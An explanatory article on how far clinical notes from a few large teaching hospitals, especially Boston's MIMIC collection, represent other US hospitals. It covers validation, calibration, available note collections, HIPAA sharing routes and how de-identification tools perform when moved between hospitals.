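# How well clinical notes from one hospital represent others, and the risks of training models on a single centre

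## Clinical notes, hospital types and what it means for a model to generalise

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors, nurses and other staff write about a patient's care. Developers train language models on them to extract facts, predict what will happen to patients and do some of the paperwork. The notes available to researchers come mostly from a few large teaching hospitals in cities, and the best-known collection, MIMIC, comes from one in Boston. Most hospitals are smaller, with different staff and patients. A model generalises if it works on patients and notes it was not trained on, which is harder when they come from a hospital that had no part in its training.

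### The record and its notes

A hospital keeps its patients' data in an electronic health record (EHR). Some of the data is coded, which means that each item, such as a potassium level, a drug order or a diagnosis code, has its own field that a program can read directly. Much of the rest, including clinicians' reasoning, is in the notes.

ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability* (2026), a standard list of health data from the US government's health technology office, defines eight types of note. An emergency department note covers the care given there. The history and physical, or admission note, describes past and current conditions at the start of a stay, and progress notes record the patient's state from then on. Clinicians write a referral note to request an opinion or a service from another clinician, who replies with a consultation note. Operative notes describe surgery,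 and procedure notes describe procedures such as endoscopy. The discharge summary covers the whole stay. Emergency departments also produce triage notes, a line or two that a nurse writes when the patient arrives.

These types of note are written very differently. Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems for Population Health* that a discharge summary usually has full sentences and clear sections. A progress note from intensive care may fit everything into one or two ungrammatical sentences, with blood pressures or ventilator settings written as unlabelled strings of digits.

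Models use this text to extract facts missing from the coded fields, such as how severe a disease is or whether a patient fell on the ward, and to predict the chance of later events, such as death or readmission within 30 days. They also summarise long records and assign the billing codes that a hospital sends to insurers. Some of these tasks depend on the hospital more than others. Any careful reader can tell whether a note mentions a fall. Readmission depends on the patient's home, the local clinics and the supply of beds, much of which is missing from the note. Billing codes are judged against those chosen by the hospital's own coders.

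### Hospitals by size, patients and staff

An academic medical centre is a large hospital with ties to a medical school. Medical students, residents (doctors in specialty training) and fellows (doctors in further training after residency) do much of the daily work there. An attending, the fully qualified doctor responsible for the patient, supervises them.

Membership of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gives a rough national count. AAMC's *Teaching Hospital Characteristics* (2026) lists 206 members among the country's 4,195 short-term general hospitals. These members make up 5% of the hospitals but have 21% of the beds and 56% of the top-level trauma centres. About 70% of them have 500 beds or more, while 71% of all hospitals have fewer than 200.

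| AAMC figures for 2024 | AAMC members | Other teaching hospitals | Non-teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hospitals | 206 | 1,042 | 2,947 |
| Median number of residents | 340 | 24 | – |
| Median stay, days | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Case mix (higher means more complex) | 2.28 | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| Median share of beds in use | 80% | 68% | 45% |
| Transfers as share of Medicare stays | 12.0% | 7.0% | 4.2% |

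A community hospital is a general hospital that serves a local population, usually with fewer specialists and few or no trainees. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 5,121 "community hospitals" out of 6,100, but that total includes academic medical centres and many specialty hospitals. Subtracting the AAMC's members and the smallest rural hospitals from the AAMC's count of 4,195 leaves roughly 2,600 community hospitals in the narrower sense. That group still includes 101 teaching hospitals with 500 beds or more and a median of 103 residents.

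Most rural hospitals, 61% according to the National Rural Health Association's *Rural Hospitals 101* (2026), are critical access hospitals, a category of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. A hospital qualifies if it has at most 25 acute beds, keeps acute patients for an average of no more than 96 hours, runs an emergency service at all hours and, with exceptions, is more than 35 miles from the next hospital (Rural Health Information Hub, *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*). There were 1,388 critical access hospitals in July 2026. Pick and Barclay's *2025 National CAH Quality Inventory & Assessment National Report* is based on answers from over 92% of them. The median hospital had 2.9 inpatients on an average day and 5,467 emergency visits a year. Only 58% offered inpatient surgery, and 27% had a labour and delivery service.

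Staffing differs just as much. A critical access hospital must have a doctor on its staff, but the doctor need not be on site, and physician assistants or nurse practitioners can run the emergency department. *Lack of 24/7 Attending Physician Coverage in US Emergency Departments, 2022* (Camargo, Boggs and colleagues, 2025), a national survey, found that 307 of the 1,205 critical access hospitals that responded did not always have an attending physician on duty. Department directors reported this themselves, and some may have been reluctant to admit a gap. *Experts Say Rural Emergency Rooms Are Increasingly Run Without Doctors* (KFF Health News) describes a three-bed emergency department in Ekalaka, Montana, that never has a doctor on site. When a patient there needed more care than the department could provide, the physician assistant called for a medical plane. After a transfer like that,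 the first hospital's notes may never record how the patient fared.

Notes from teaching hospitals are a much poorer sample of hospitals than of inpatients. According to *A Data Book* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, teaching hospitals of all sizes make up 30% of about 4,400 general acute care hospitals but account for 71% of inpatient stays. Critical access hospitals make up another 30% of hospitals and account for 2% of stays. Many teaching hospitals, though, have a couple of dozen residents and bear little resemblance to an academic medical centre.

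### How a model learns from notes

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. This needs no labels, and the model learns vocabulary, abbreviations and typical phrasing from it. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of a particular task or from a particular hospital.

In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a case from four New York City hospitals in one health system. They started from a model with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), pretrained on about 7.2 million notes from 387,144 patients. The notes contained some 4.1 billion words by physicians, residents, fellows, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Pretraining hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learned to fill them in.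 The team then fine-tuned the model on 161,773 history and physical notes, each labelled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. The model could read only the first 512 tokens of a note, so it missed the end of longer admission notes.

A third approach is to use a large general-purpose model without training it for the task. The user gives the model a note and a written instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and the model answers. This requires no training labels from any hospital, but someone still has to write the instruction and check the answers using some hospital's notes.

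### Which patients the test uses

Developers can test a model on patients from the same hospital whose data they left out of training (internal validation), on later patients from that hospital (temporal validation), or on patients from another hospital (geographic validation). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses these terms.

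Testing a model on patients held back from training shows whether it has learned a pattern or memorised its examples. But the test patients come from the same hospital, where the same staff wrote their notes in the same templates. As Tamang and colleagues point out, a random split trains and tests a model on one population. Later patients are a harder test because treatments, staff and record systems change. Rahman and colleagues built one test set from a random tenth of the notes up to June 2021 and another from the notes of new patients from July to December 2021.

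Neither set includes a new hospital. All four hospitals supplied training notes, so separate scores for each, though useful, don't measure how the model performs at a hospital it wasn't trained on. Van Calster and colleagues use "external validation" for tests on later patients as well as tests in other places. For clinical notes, it is more informative to reserve the term for tests on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

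### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Suppose a model predicts the risk of readmission for ten patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and ten at a new one. To keep the arithmetic easy, both groups have the same ten predicted risks.

| Predicted risk | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | readmitted | readmitted |
| 0.70 | readmitted | no |
| 0.60 | no | no |
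| 0.50 | readmitted | readmitted |
| 0.40 | no | no |
| 0.30 | readmitted | no |
| 0.25 | no | no |
| 0.20 | no | no |
| 0.15 | no | no |
| 0.10 | no | no |

The AUC, also called the c-statistic in medical statistics, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the home hospital, four patients came back and six did not, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The patients at 0.80 and 0.70 each outrank all six who did not come back, the one at 0.50 outranks five, and the one at 0.30 outranks four. The model therefore puts 21 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 21/24 = 0.875.

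The AUPRC measures how well the model fills the top of the list with patients who are readmitted. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, and recall is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flags. A common way to compute the AUPRC is to go down the list, note the precision at each readmitted patient, and average these values. At the home hospital, the readmitted patients are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 6, where precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, so the average is 0.85. Chance level is the frequency of the outcome, which is 0.4 here.

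Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 4.0, and four patients returned. The agreement also holds within each half of the list. The top five risks add up to 3.0 and three of those patients returned, while the bottom five add up to 1.0 and one returned.

At the new hospital, only two patients were readmitted. There are now 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and the model orders 14 correctly, so the AUC is again 0.875. But the model forecast four readmissions and two occurred, so its predicted risks are on average double the observed rate. If a nurse phones everyone with a risk of 0.50 or more, she makes four calls at each hospital, reaching three patients who are later readmitted at the home hospital and two at the new one. The AUPRC drops to 0.75, but its chance level also drops, from 0.4 to 0.2, so raw AUPRC scores are a poor way to compare hospitals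 with different readmission rates.

Ten patients are too few to prove anything, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. They also describe the same pattern in a much larger dataset, over time instead of between hospitals. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, kept an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85 across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. By the end of that period, it predicted a death rate of 7.6%, while the actual rate was 2.8%.

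*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* is a smaller study, but it does test a model across hospitals, leaving out each of four centres in turn. The model is for dialysis patients and uses no notes. At one centre the AUC was a respectable 0.773, but the calibration intercept was −2.869, where 0 is ideal, which suggests that the predicted risks were far too high. That centre had only 77 patients, so the exact figure is not very reliable. At another centre the AUC was 0.462, below chance.

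One reason a model can perform worse at another hospital is that the condition it predicts may be more or less common there. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model can still be accurate despite such a difference if its inputs account for it. Otherwise, its predicted risks will be wrong even where it still ranks patients correctly. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in practice, calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates) is usually more easily degraded than ranking.

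### When one hospital's result is evidence about another's

Hospitals mostly have to rely on results from elsewhere. ONC reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their record system in 2024. Small, rural and critical access hospitals were less likely to use it. Most of these tools come ready-made. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* summarises research by Nong and her team in which 79% of hospitals named their record vendor as a source of such tools.

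One good external result supports a model less than it seems to. Van Calster and colleagues call it "only a snapshot", because performance can vary widely between groups of patients. For example, a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 had a pooled AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but the plausible range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Actual deaths in a new group could be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it.

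A model can score lower on outside data partly because of which patients are in it. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on outside data, the median AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the data used to develop them. About a third of the fall came from the test patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank by risk.

A model's score at one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at another unless there is reason to think that what the model relies on is present in both. For a model that reads clinical notes, this includes the patients, the outcome, who writes the notes, what they choose to record and the words they use.

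## Which hospitals the available note collections come from

Few hospitals let outside researchers read their notes. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has supplied notes for more public research tasks than any other hospital. Some health systems and companies hold far larger collections, which they keep to themselves or sell.

### The collections researchers can obtain

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a family of datasets of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. The records are de-identified, meaning that details that could reveal who a patient is have been removed or replaced. The current set of notes, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients.

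Although MIMIC-IV is named for intensive care, many of its patients never needed it. *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) explains that the dataset covers people who went to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. The hospital kept their records in a custom system, whereas many hospitals buy a system from a vendor. The released summaries lack the social history section, where doctors record details such as a patient's work and housing.

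MIT's documentation for MIMIC-IV-Note lists only discharge summaries and radiology reports. A model trained on this release learns from what doctors wrote at the end of a stay, but not from the admission, progress or nursing notes from the days before. An older release, MIMIC-III, covers only intensive care but includes admission and progress notes, and researchers still use it. *MIMIC-III-Ext-Notes* (Liu, Bouvier and colleagues), published in February 2026, is an annotated set of its notes.

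Access is free, but researchers must apply through PhysioNet, a data repository with roots at MIT and Beth Israel. According to Barlas, they must give a reference, describe their research and pass a course on research with human subjects. They also sign an agreement not to identify patients or share their access. Students, company staff and independent researchers can all apply. PhysioNet warns in its *Latest News* that staffing changes are likely to cause significant delays.

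The other long-standing source is a series of shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers give many teams the same labelled notes. The series began in 2006 as i2b2 and is now called n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). Its datasets can be tiny by today's standards. The 2012 set has at most 310 notes, in which teams had to find treatments, hospital departments and events such as admissions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, used the 2012 set to test a model from New York and described the notes as coming from Beth Israel. The catalogue entry for their project at NYU Langone Health instead lists the source as Partners HealthCare, another Boston hospital group.

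In *ER-REASON*, Molina, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) describe a newer collection of 25,174 notes from 3,437 emergency patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which they call a large academic medical center. It includes emergency doctors' notes, admission notes, progress notes and consultations, none of which are in MIMIC-IV-Note. But the team kept only visits by patients with a discharge summary on file. According to the dataset's column descriptions, that summary comes from an earlier hospital encounter, so someone arriving at UCSF for the first time would not qualify.

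| Collection | Hospital | Years of care | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2001–2012 | Intensive care notes of many types | Free after identity check, training and signed agreement |
| MIMIC-IV-Note | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2008–2019 | 331,794 discharge summaries; 2,321,355 radiology reports | Same as MIMIC-III |
| i2b2 2012 | Boston; accounts of the hospital differ | – | At most 310 notes | Application to the n2c2 portal |
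| ER-REASON | UCSF, San Francisco | 2022–2024 | 25,174 notes and reports of seven types | Same as MIMIC-III, plus a request to the dataset's authors |

### Shares by hospital, country and language

In *A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks in Clinical Natural Language*, Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2021) counted which hospitals supplied notes for public tasks up to 2021. They found 47 tasks, all described in English-language papers. MIMIC supplied notes for 15 of them, Partners HealthCare contributed to eight, and Beth Israel Deaconess contributed to seven more outside MIMIC. Medical centres in Pittsburgh contributed to five tasks, centres in Texas to four, and the Mayo Clinic and Harborview in Seattle to three each. Gao and colleagues classify all of these as tertiary academic medical centres, meaning teaching hospitals that take patients needing specialised care from other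 hospitals. Boston hospitals may have contributed to as many as 30 of the 47 tasks, but the total could be lower because some tasks use notes from several sources.

Searching beyond the United States finds notes from more countries, but many of the datasets are unavailable. In *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified 192 clinical text datasets that their creators described as public. The team obtained 91 on request, another 14 were available under regulated access, and the remaining 87 were unavailable. The available datasets contain more than 10 million records in nine languages from 14 countries, none of them in Africa or Oceania.

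Wu and colleagues also found that intensive care was the most common clinical focus (16.8%), ahead of respiratory disease (12.1%) and cardiovascular disease (10.3%). Intensive care notes poorly represent the notes of a small rural hospital that transfers its sickest patients.

Published research using notes that researchers don't share is also concentrated in a few countries and languages. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, 2026) reviewed 226 studies from 2014 to early 2024 that applied language software to cancer patients' notes. The main authors worked in the United States in 58.8% of the studies, in China in 8.8% and in Spain in 8%. The notes were in English in 69% of the studies, Spanish in 9.7% and Chinese in 8%.

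In that review, 161 studies (71.2%) used documents from one institution. Another 62 used documents from several institutions in the same country, three did not give enough information to tell, and none used documents from more than one country. A study with notes from one institution cannot have tested its model at another, so at most 65 of the 226 studies (29%) could have included external validation. The real number may well be lower, because a team with notes from several hospitals can pool them and split them at random into training and test sets.

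Almost half of these studies (110) gave no information about the patients behind the notes, and 150 described the type of note vaguely or not at all, so readers at another hospital would have trouble judging whether the findings apply to them. Only 28 used public notes or made their own public. The review covers one disease and mostly predates large general-purpose models, so its figures may not hold for newer work or other specialties.

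### How one hospital's notes became a standard

Beth Israel's role dates to 1975, when researchers at MIT and the hospital began collecting electrocardiograms to study irregular heartbeats, according to Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*. They decided to share the recordings, which few researchers did at the time, and expected fewer than a dozen groups to want them. Over the following decade, they mailed about 100 copies on tape. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* reports that the recordings eventually became part of a federal requirement for testing commercial algorithms.

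That work led to PhysioNet in 1999. According to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, the US National Institutes of Health funded it, and one of its three founding groups was at Beth Israel. MIMIC therefore came from a hospital that already had close ties to MIT and experience of sharing data, rather than one chosen as typical of American hospitals.

Once the notes were available, using them was much easier than negotiating with a new hospital. The shared tasks gave researchers another reason to use the same notes by providing labels and earlier scores. Labelling is expensive because it takes people with medical knowledge, and most hand-labelled sets cover only a few hundred discharge summaries. The earlier scores let a team compare a new model with older ones straight away, which it couldn't do with notes from a different hospital.

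Other researchers then build new datasets from MIMIC. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (November 2026), for example, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, based mainly in Munich, turned 300,720 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables with entries for allergies, past illnesses, medicines, examination findings and so on. They used simple rules for the predictable sections and Google's Gemini models for the harder ones, at a total cost of about €1,900. Three doctors checked samples of the Gemini output against the original text and found 92.2% to 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section.

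The tables save later researchers a lot of work, but they also reflect the Boston hospital's way of writing. The software divides a summary into sections using headings that are common in these notes and the order in which they usually appear. The team discarded summaries that did not fit, including some in the template of an outside dictation system. The remaining summaries are more uniform than the notes the hospital produced, and the same software might do much worse on another hospital's summaries.

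Schwethelm and colleagues then used the tables to build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It has 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions, while an earlier benchmark also built from MIMIC has 2,400 cases covering four. An AI agent (a model that can call software tools) starts with the patient's presentation and requests examinations, laboratory tests or scans. The software returns results from the patient's record. If the agent requests a troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the record has no result, the software returns a message that the laboratory cannot perform the test.

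An agent can only get results that Beth Israel's doctors obtained. The team also selected patients whose records had enough evidence for a diagnosis, which for a heart attack could mean requiring an electrocardiogram. This is sensible for a test with right answers, but it excludes patients with incomplete work-ups, who may be common in hospitals with fewer tests on site. The larger models got 82% to 88% of the diagnoses right. These scores are useful for comparing models on well-documented patients in Boston, but are a much weaker guide to how often the models would be right in a three-bed emergency department. The paper lists text lost to de-identification, missing dates and copied passages as limitations, but not the use of a single hospital.

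Many datasets are derived from MIMIC. Schwethelm and colleagues describe one that collects the account of the hospital stay from 270,033 summaries to train models to summarise, and another that breaks about 267,000 summaries into short clinical events. A search for "llm" on PhysioNet returns 22 resources, and six of the first ten have MIMIC in their names. One of these, *MIMIC-Ext-SynNotes*, came out in October 2026. It contains versions of all the notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, reworded by language models because the originals are few by the standards of language model training. This produces more text to train on, but all of it still describes patients from one hospital.

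The same dependence affects pretraining. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* that the vast majority of clinical language models learn from a small set of public sources, MIMIC and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. PubMed contains no hospital notes, so if a developer pretrains on these two sources, then fine-tunes and tests on a MIMIC benchmark, every clinical note used comes from Beth Israel.

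### Private collections

Large health systems can avoid this by training on their own notes. The model with 109 million parameters in the previous section was trained on 7.2 million notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. Jiang, Liu and colleagues collected these notes from four hospitals between 2011 and 2020, but the hospitals did not contribute equally. The last row of the table below is the total minus the first two hospitals.

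| Hospital | Notes | Share of notes | Average words per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisch Hospital, Manhattan | 4,342,602 | 60% | 548 |
| NYU Langone Hospital–Brooklyn | 1,337,352 | 18% | 824 |
| Long Island and the orthopedic hospital together | 1,567,740 | 22% | 401 |

A model trained on notes from all four hospitals mostly learns from Tisch. The label "multi-hospital" is little guide to how much each hospital contributed to a collection. Notes also differ within one health system, and the average Brooklyn note is 50% longer than the average Tisch note. The figures don't explain the difference, but Brooklyn's doctors may write more, or the mix of note types may differ.

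NYU Langone has since assembled a much larger collection. The 2026 version of *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes 180,487,092 notes and reports from 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. That is 68 times as many documents as in MIMIC-IV-Note. The new collection adds pathology and radiology reports and covers more years, but it all comes from the same health system. NYU cannot make it public, so the team plans to let trusted researchers submit models, which it would score on the notes without showing them to anyone outside NYU.

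Some companies combine records from many providers. Truveta says it receives all the notes from a patient's care, including progress notes, nursing evaluations, referral notes and discharge summaries. Its own language model extracts facts from them, such as the stage of a cancer or the reason a patient stopped a drug, and links these to the coded data. Researchers who work with these facts don't see the hospital's original wording. They can still study a disease, but they can learn little about whether a model can read that hospital's notes.

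HealthVerity has announced a de-identified dataset built from more than 2.5 billion notes, using methods meant to preserve the full note. It markets the data to drug companies and for life-science research and analytics. A collection that size could in principle include many community hospitals. But to study how well one hospital's notes represent others, a researcher would need to know which type of hospital each note came from and be able to train a model on some hospitals and test it on others.

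### What open notes made possible

The case for MIMIC is strong, partly because some researchers could not have done their work without it. Tom Pollard, now PhysioNet's technical director, was a doctoral student in London around 2009. Merchant writes that hospitals there generated plenty of data on critically ill patients but had few means of preparing it for research. Pollard found MIMIC online, and it became central to his dissertation. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley, told Merchant that "friction" in getting data often holds research back, and that researchers abandon the riskiest ideas first when access is slow and expensive.

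Other people can also check work done on MIMIC, because they can get the same notes and run the same code. Johnson and colleagues maintain a public repository of code for working with the data, and the access agreement requires researchers who publish results to share their code. NYU has published its code and some synthetic data, but nobody outside can repeat the main experiments on the original notes. MIMIC gives outsiders more to examine than any private collection does, which also helps critics. Barlas, for example, worked largely from public documentation.

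Barlas argues that MIMIC suits only a narrow set of purposes, and that researchers use it for others because there are few alternatives of similar size. One analysis she cites found that 65.6% of the patients in MIMIC-IV were white. Hospital ranking data suggest that several non-white groups make up a much smaller share of Beth Israel's patients than of the surrounding community. Some of the people who helped build MIMIC-IV also took part in a review of 7,000 clinical AI papers, which found that more than half of the databases came from the United States or China.

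These criticisms matter less when a model is trained on another hospital's notes and only tested on MIMIC. Both NYU teams used MIMIC-III this way to test models trained in New York. Without an open collection, they would have had to persuade another hospital to share its notes or run the test for them. But Beth Israel and NYU Langone are both large teaching centres in big north-eastern cities, and none of the open collections described here could be used to test a model on a rural hospital's notes.

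## How privacy law and de-identification limit which notes can be shared

Researchers often blame privacy law for the shortage of notes. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, from NYU, for example, attributes the reliance on MIMIC and PubMed to privacy concerns. The main US privacy law for hospitals, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), gives them several ways to share notes for research, but all of them take work, and most involve removing some information from the notes.

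### The lawful routes in the United States

A hospital can ask each patient to sign an authorisation. This is practical for a trial with 200 volunteers, but not for a million old notes, because many of the patients will have moved or died.

A review board can waive the requirement for patients' signed consent if a study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy and researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) describe such a study in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*. It took place at Providence, a community health system with urban and rural sites in seven states. The board waived consent, and the team ran language models on 25,217 notes to find pregnant women without stable housing. The notes stayed within Providence's own systems.

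The third route is a limited data set, which keeps dates, towns and full postcodes but leaves out names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created this route after hearing many concerns that its de-identification standard could limit research, according to the 2002 commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A hospital can also hire a contractor to prepare the data. HHS's *Limited Data Set*, a page of official answers, gives the example of a contractor who converts patients' addresses into counties.

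The last two routes produce de-identified data, which HIPAA no longer restricts. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, all parts of dates except the year, ages over 89, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under expert determination, a person with statistical training must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, and document why.

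| Route | What the hospital needs | What can stay in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Each patient's signature | Whatever the patient agreed to |
| Waiver | A review board's approval | What the study needs |
| Limited data set | A signed agreement with the recipient | Dates, ages, town, state, postcode |
| Safe Harbor | Removal of 18 kinds of identifier | Year, state, usually three digits of the postcode |
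| Expert determination | A documented finding of very small risk | Whatever the expert finds safe |

The government has not amended the section on de-identification and limited data sets since 2013, according to the regulation's online text as of July 2026 (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). The official explanation, HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information*, dates from 2012.

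HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" rule, which applies to waivers and limited data sets. A hospital cannot disclose a patient's entire record without a specific justification. The rule is easier to meet for a study of falls or housing than for pretraining, where developers want as much text as they can get.

### Why free text is harder than coded data

A hospital can delete the columns for name, address and telephone number from a table of coded data, but in a note an identifier can appear anywhere and may look like an ordinary word. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, give the example of a patient referred to "Alzheimer's clinic". Most software would classify "Alzheimer" as a disease, but at a hospital with a Dr Alzheimer it is a person's name. Their own system missed names in phrases such as "saw Guy in PT". It also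 wrongly removed "St. Jude" from "St. Jude valve", a type of artificial heart valve.

Other identifiers make sense only to people who know the hospital. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, studied 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Staff there write "TCH" for the hospital and refer to buildings by name and to colleagues by pager number. The strongest language model they tested missed 211 of 5,322 identifiers, including 61 local ones like these. An expert also checked 49 items that the models had removed but the human annotators had not marked, and all 49 were real identifiers.

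It is unclear how much information about hospitals and their staff the law requires hospitals to remove. Safe Harbor covers identifiers of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members, so Hartman and colleagues describe hospital and doctor names as categories that one dataset added to the standard. Palacios and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor's catch-all category covers a hospital's abbreviations and building names. Cautious hospitals remove all of these, which is much of the work of de-identification. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, counted 6,901 names in 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford, and only 31 were patients' names.

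De-identification software needs high recall, the share of identifiers that it finds. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes with 10 identifiers each, or a million in all. At 99% recall, the software misses 10,000 identifiers. If the misses are random, each note has about a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) of having no identifiers left, so roughly 9,600 notes still contain at least one. Many of the missed identifiers will be dates or doctors' initials, but some will be patients' names.

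People miss more identifiers than good software does. Hartman and colleagues cite an average human recall of 81%. An older estimate is that cleaning a note by hand takes 87 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 notes would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Safe Harbor's text doesn't allow for any rate of error, so a hospital that relies on software alone cannot be sure it has complied. Expert determination fits imperfect software better because it depends on how much risk of re-identification remains.

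A note with no direct identifiers can still reveal who the patient is. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, a Chinese team checked 500 notes it had de-identified to the Safe Harbor standard. The team found no names or addresses, but seven notes (1.4%) contained details that might have identified the patient indirectly.

### The burden on small hospitals

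HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires hospitals to remove every geographic unit smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of the ZIP code. If the area sharing those digits has 20,000 people or fewer, the hospital must replace them with 000. Only 17 areas were that small in the 2000 census, so this limit affects few patients directly.

Rare conditions are a bigger problem. The median critical access hospital has 2.9 inpatients on a given day. If each stays three days, the hospital has about 350 stays a year. A condition that affects one inpatient in 350 would then identify one person to a reader who knows the hospital and the year. At a hospital with 35,000 stays, the same condition would describe a hundred people. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of discharge data from Washington State that omitted names but listed hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Researchers used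 news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

The "actual knowledge" condition is also harder to meet in a small town, where the person preparing the data may recognise the patient in a note about a grain elevator accident.

Sharing notes also costs a small hospital more per stay, because legal review, software, labelled examples and a final check cost much the same whatever the number of patients. If they came to $100,000 (an invented figure), the large hospital would pay about $3 per stay for a year of notes and the small one about $290.

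Removing geographic details also makes it harder to tell which places a collection covers. A company may pool notes from hundreds of hospitals, but a researcher who sees only the state and three digits of a postcode cannot tell a county's only hospital from a suburban one. The 2010 review *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* listed the loss of hospital names and cities as a drawback for research. A limited data set can still lawfully include the town, and an expert may approve a broad label such as "rural, under 25 beds". Safe Harbor doesn't list hospital size or type as an identifier, though a label that fits only two hospitals in a state nearly identifies them.

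### Moving de-identification software between hospitals

A hospital without its own labelled notes can use de-identification software trained elsewhere. But this software is also a model trained on notes, so it may perform worse at a new hospital.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, 2019) trained a model on Boston notes and tested it on 200 notes from the University of Florida. Kuo and colleagues tried existing de-identification tools, including AnonCAT, in Oxford. At Stanford, Posada, Datta and colleagues (*SHIELD*, 2026) trained a small model on about 13,000 local notes that a larger model had labelled, and tested it on Boston notes. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, 2026) trained models on referral letters from Alberta and tested them on MIMIC.

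| Move | Identifiers | Recall at home | Recall at new hospital | After local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Florida (Yang and colleagues) | All | 0.950 | 0.865 | 0.940 |
| AnonCAT to Oxford (Kuo and colleagues) | Phone numbers | – | 0.236 | 0.987 |
| AnonCAT to Oxford (Kuo and colleagues) | Names | – | 0.981 | 0.785 |
| Stanford to Boston (Posada and colleagues) | Hospital names | 0.79 | 0.39 | – |
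| Stanford to Boston (Posada and colleagues) | Doctors' names | 0.90 | 0.85 | – |
| Alberta to MIMIC, BERT (Zambare and colleagues) | All | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Alberta to MIMIC, Qwen-7B (Zambare and colleagues) | All | 0.90 | 0.64 | – |

De-identification tools usually do worst on identifiers with a local format. AnonCAT missed most of Oxford's phone numbers because they were internal extensions and bleep (pager) numbers. It learned to find them after training on 365 local examples. The same training made it worse at finding names, possibly because it lost some of what it had learned before, and a hospital that checked only phone numbers would have missed this decline.

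The evidence on hospital names is less clear. Posada and colleagues conclude that the ability to detect them does not transfer between hospitals, but another Stanford model in their study, trained on radiology reports, found 87% of the hospital names in the Boston notes. The two models learned from different labels, so the labelling may matter as much as the hospital that supplied the training notes.

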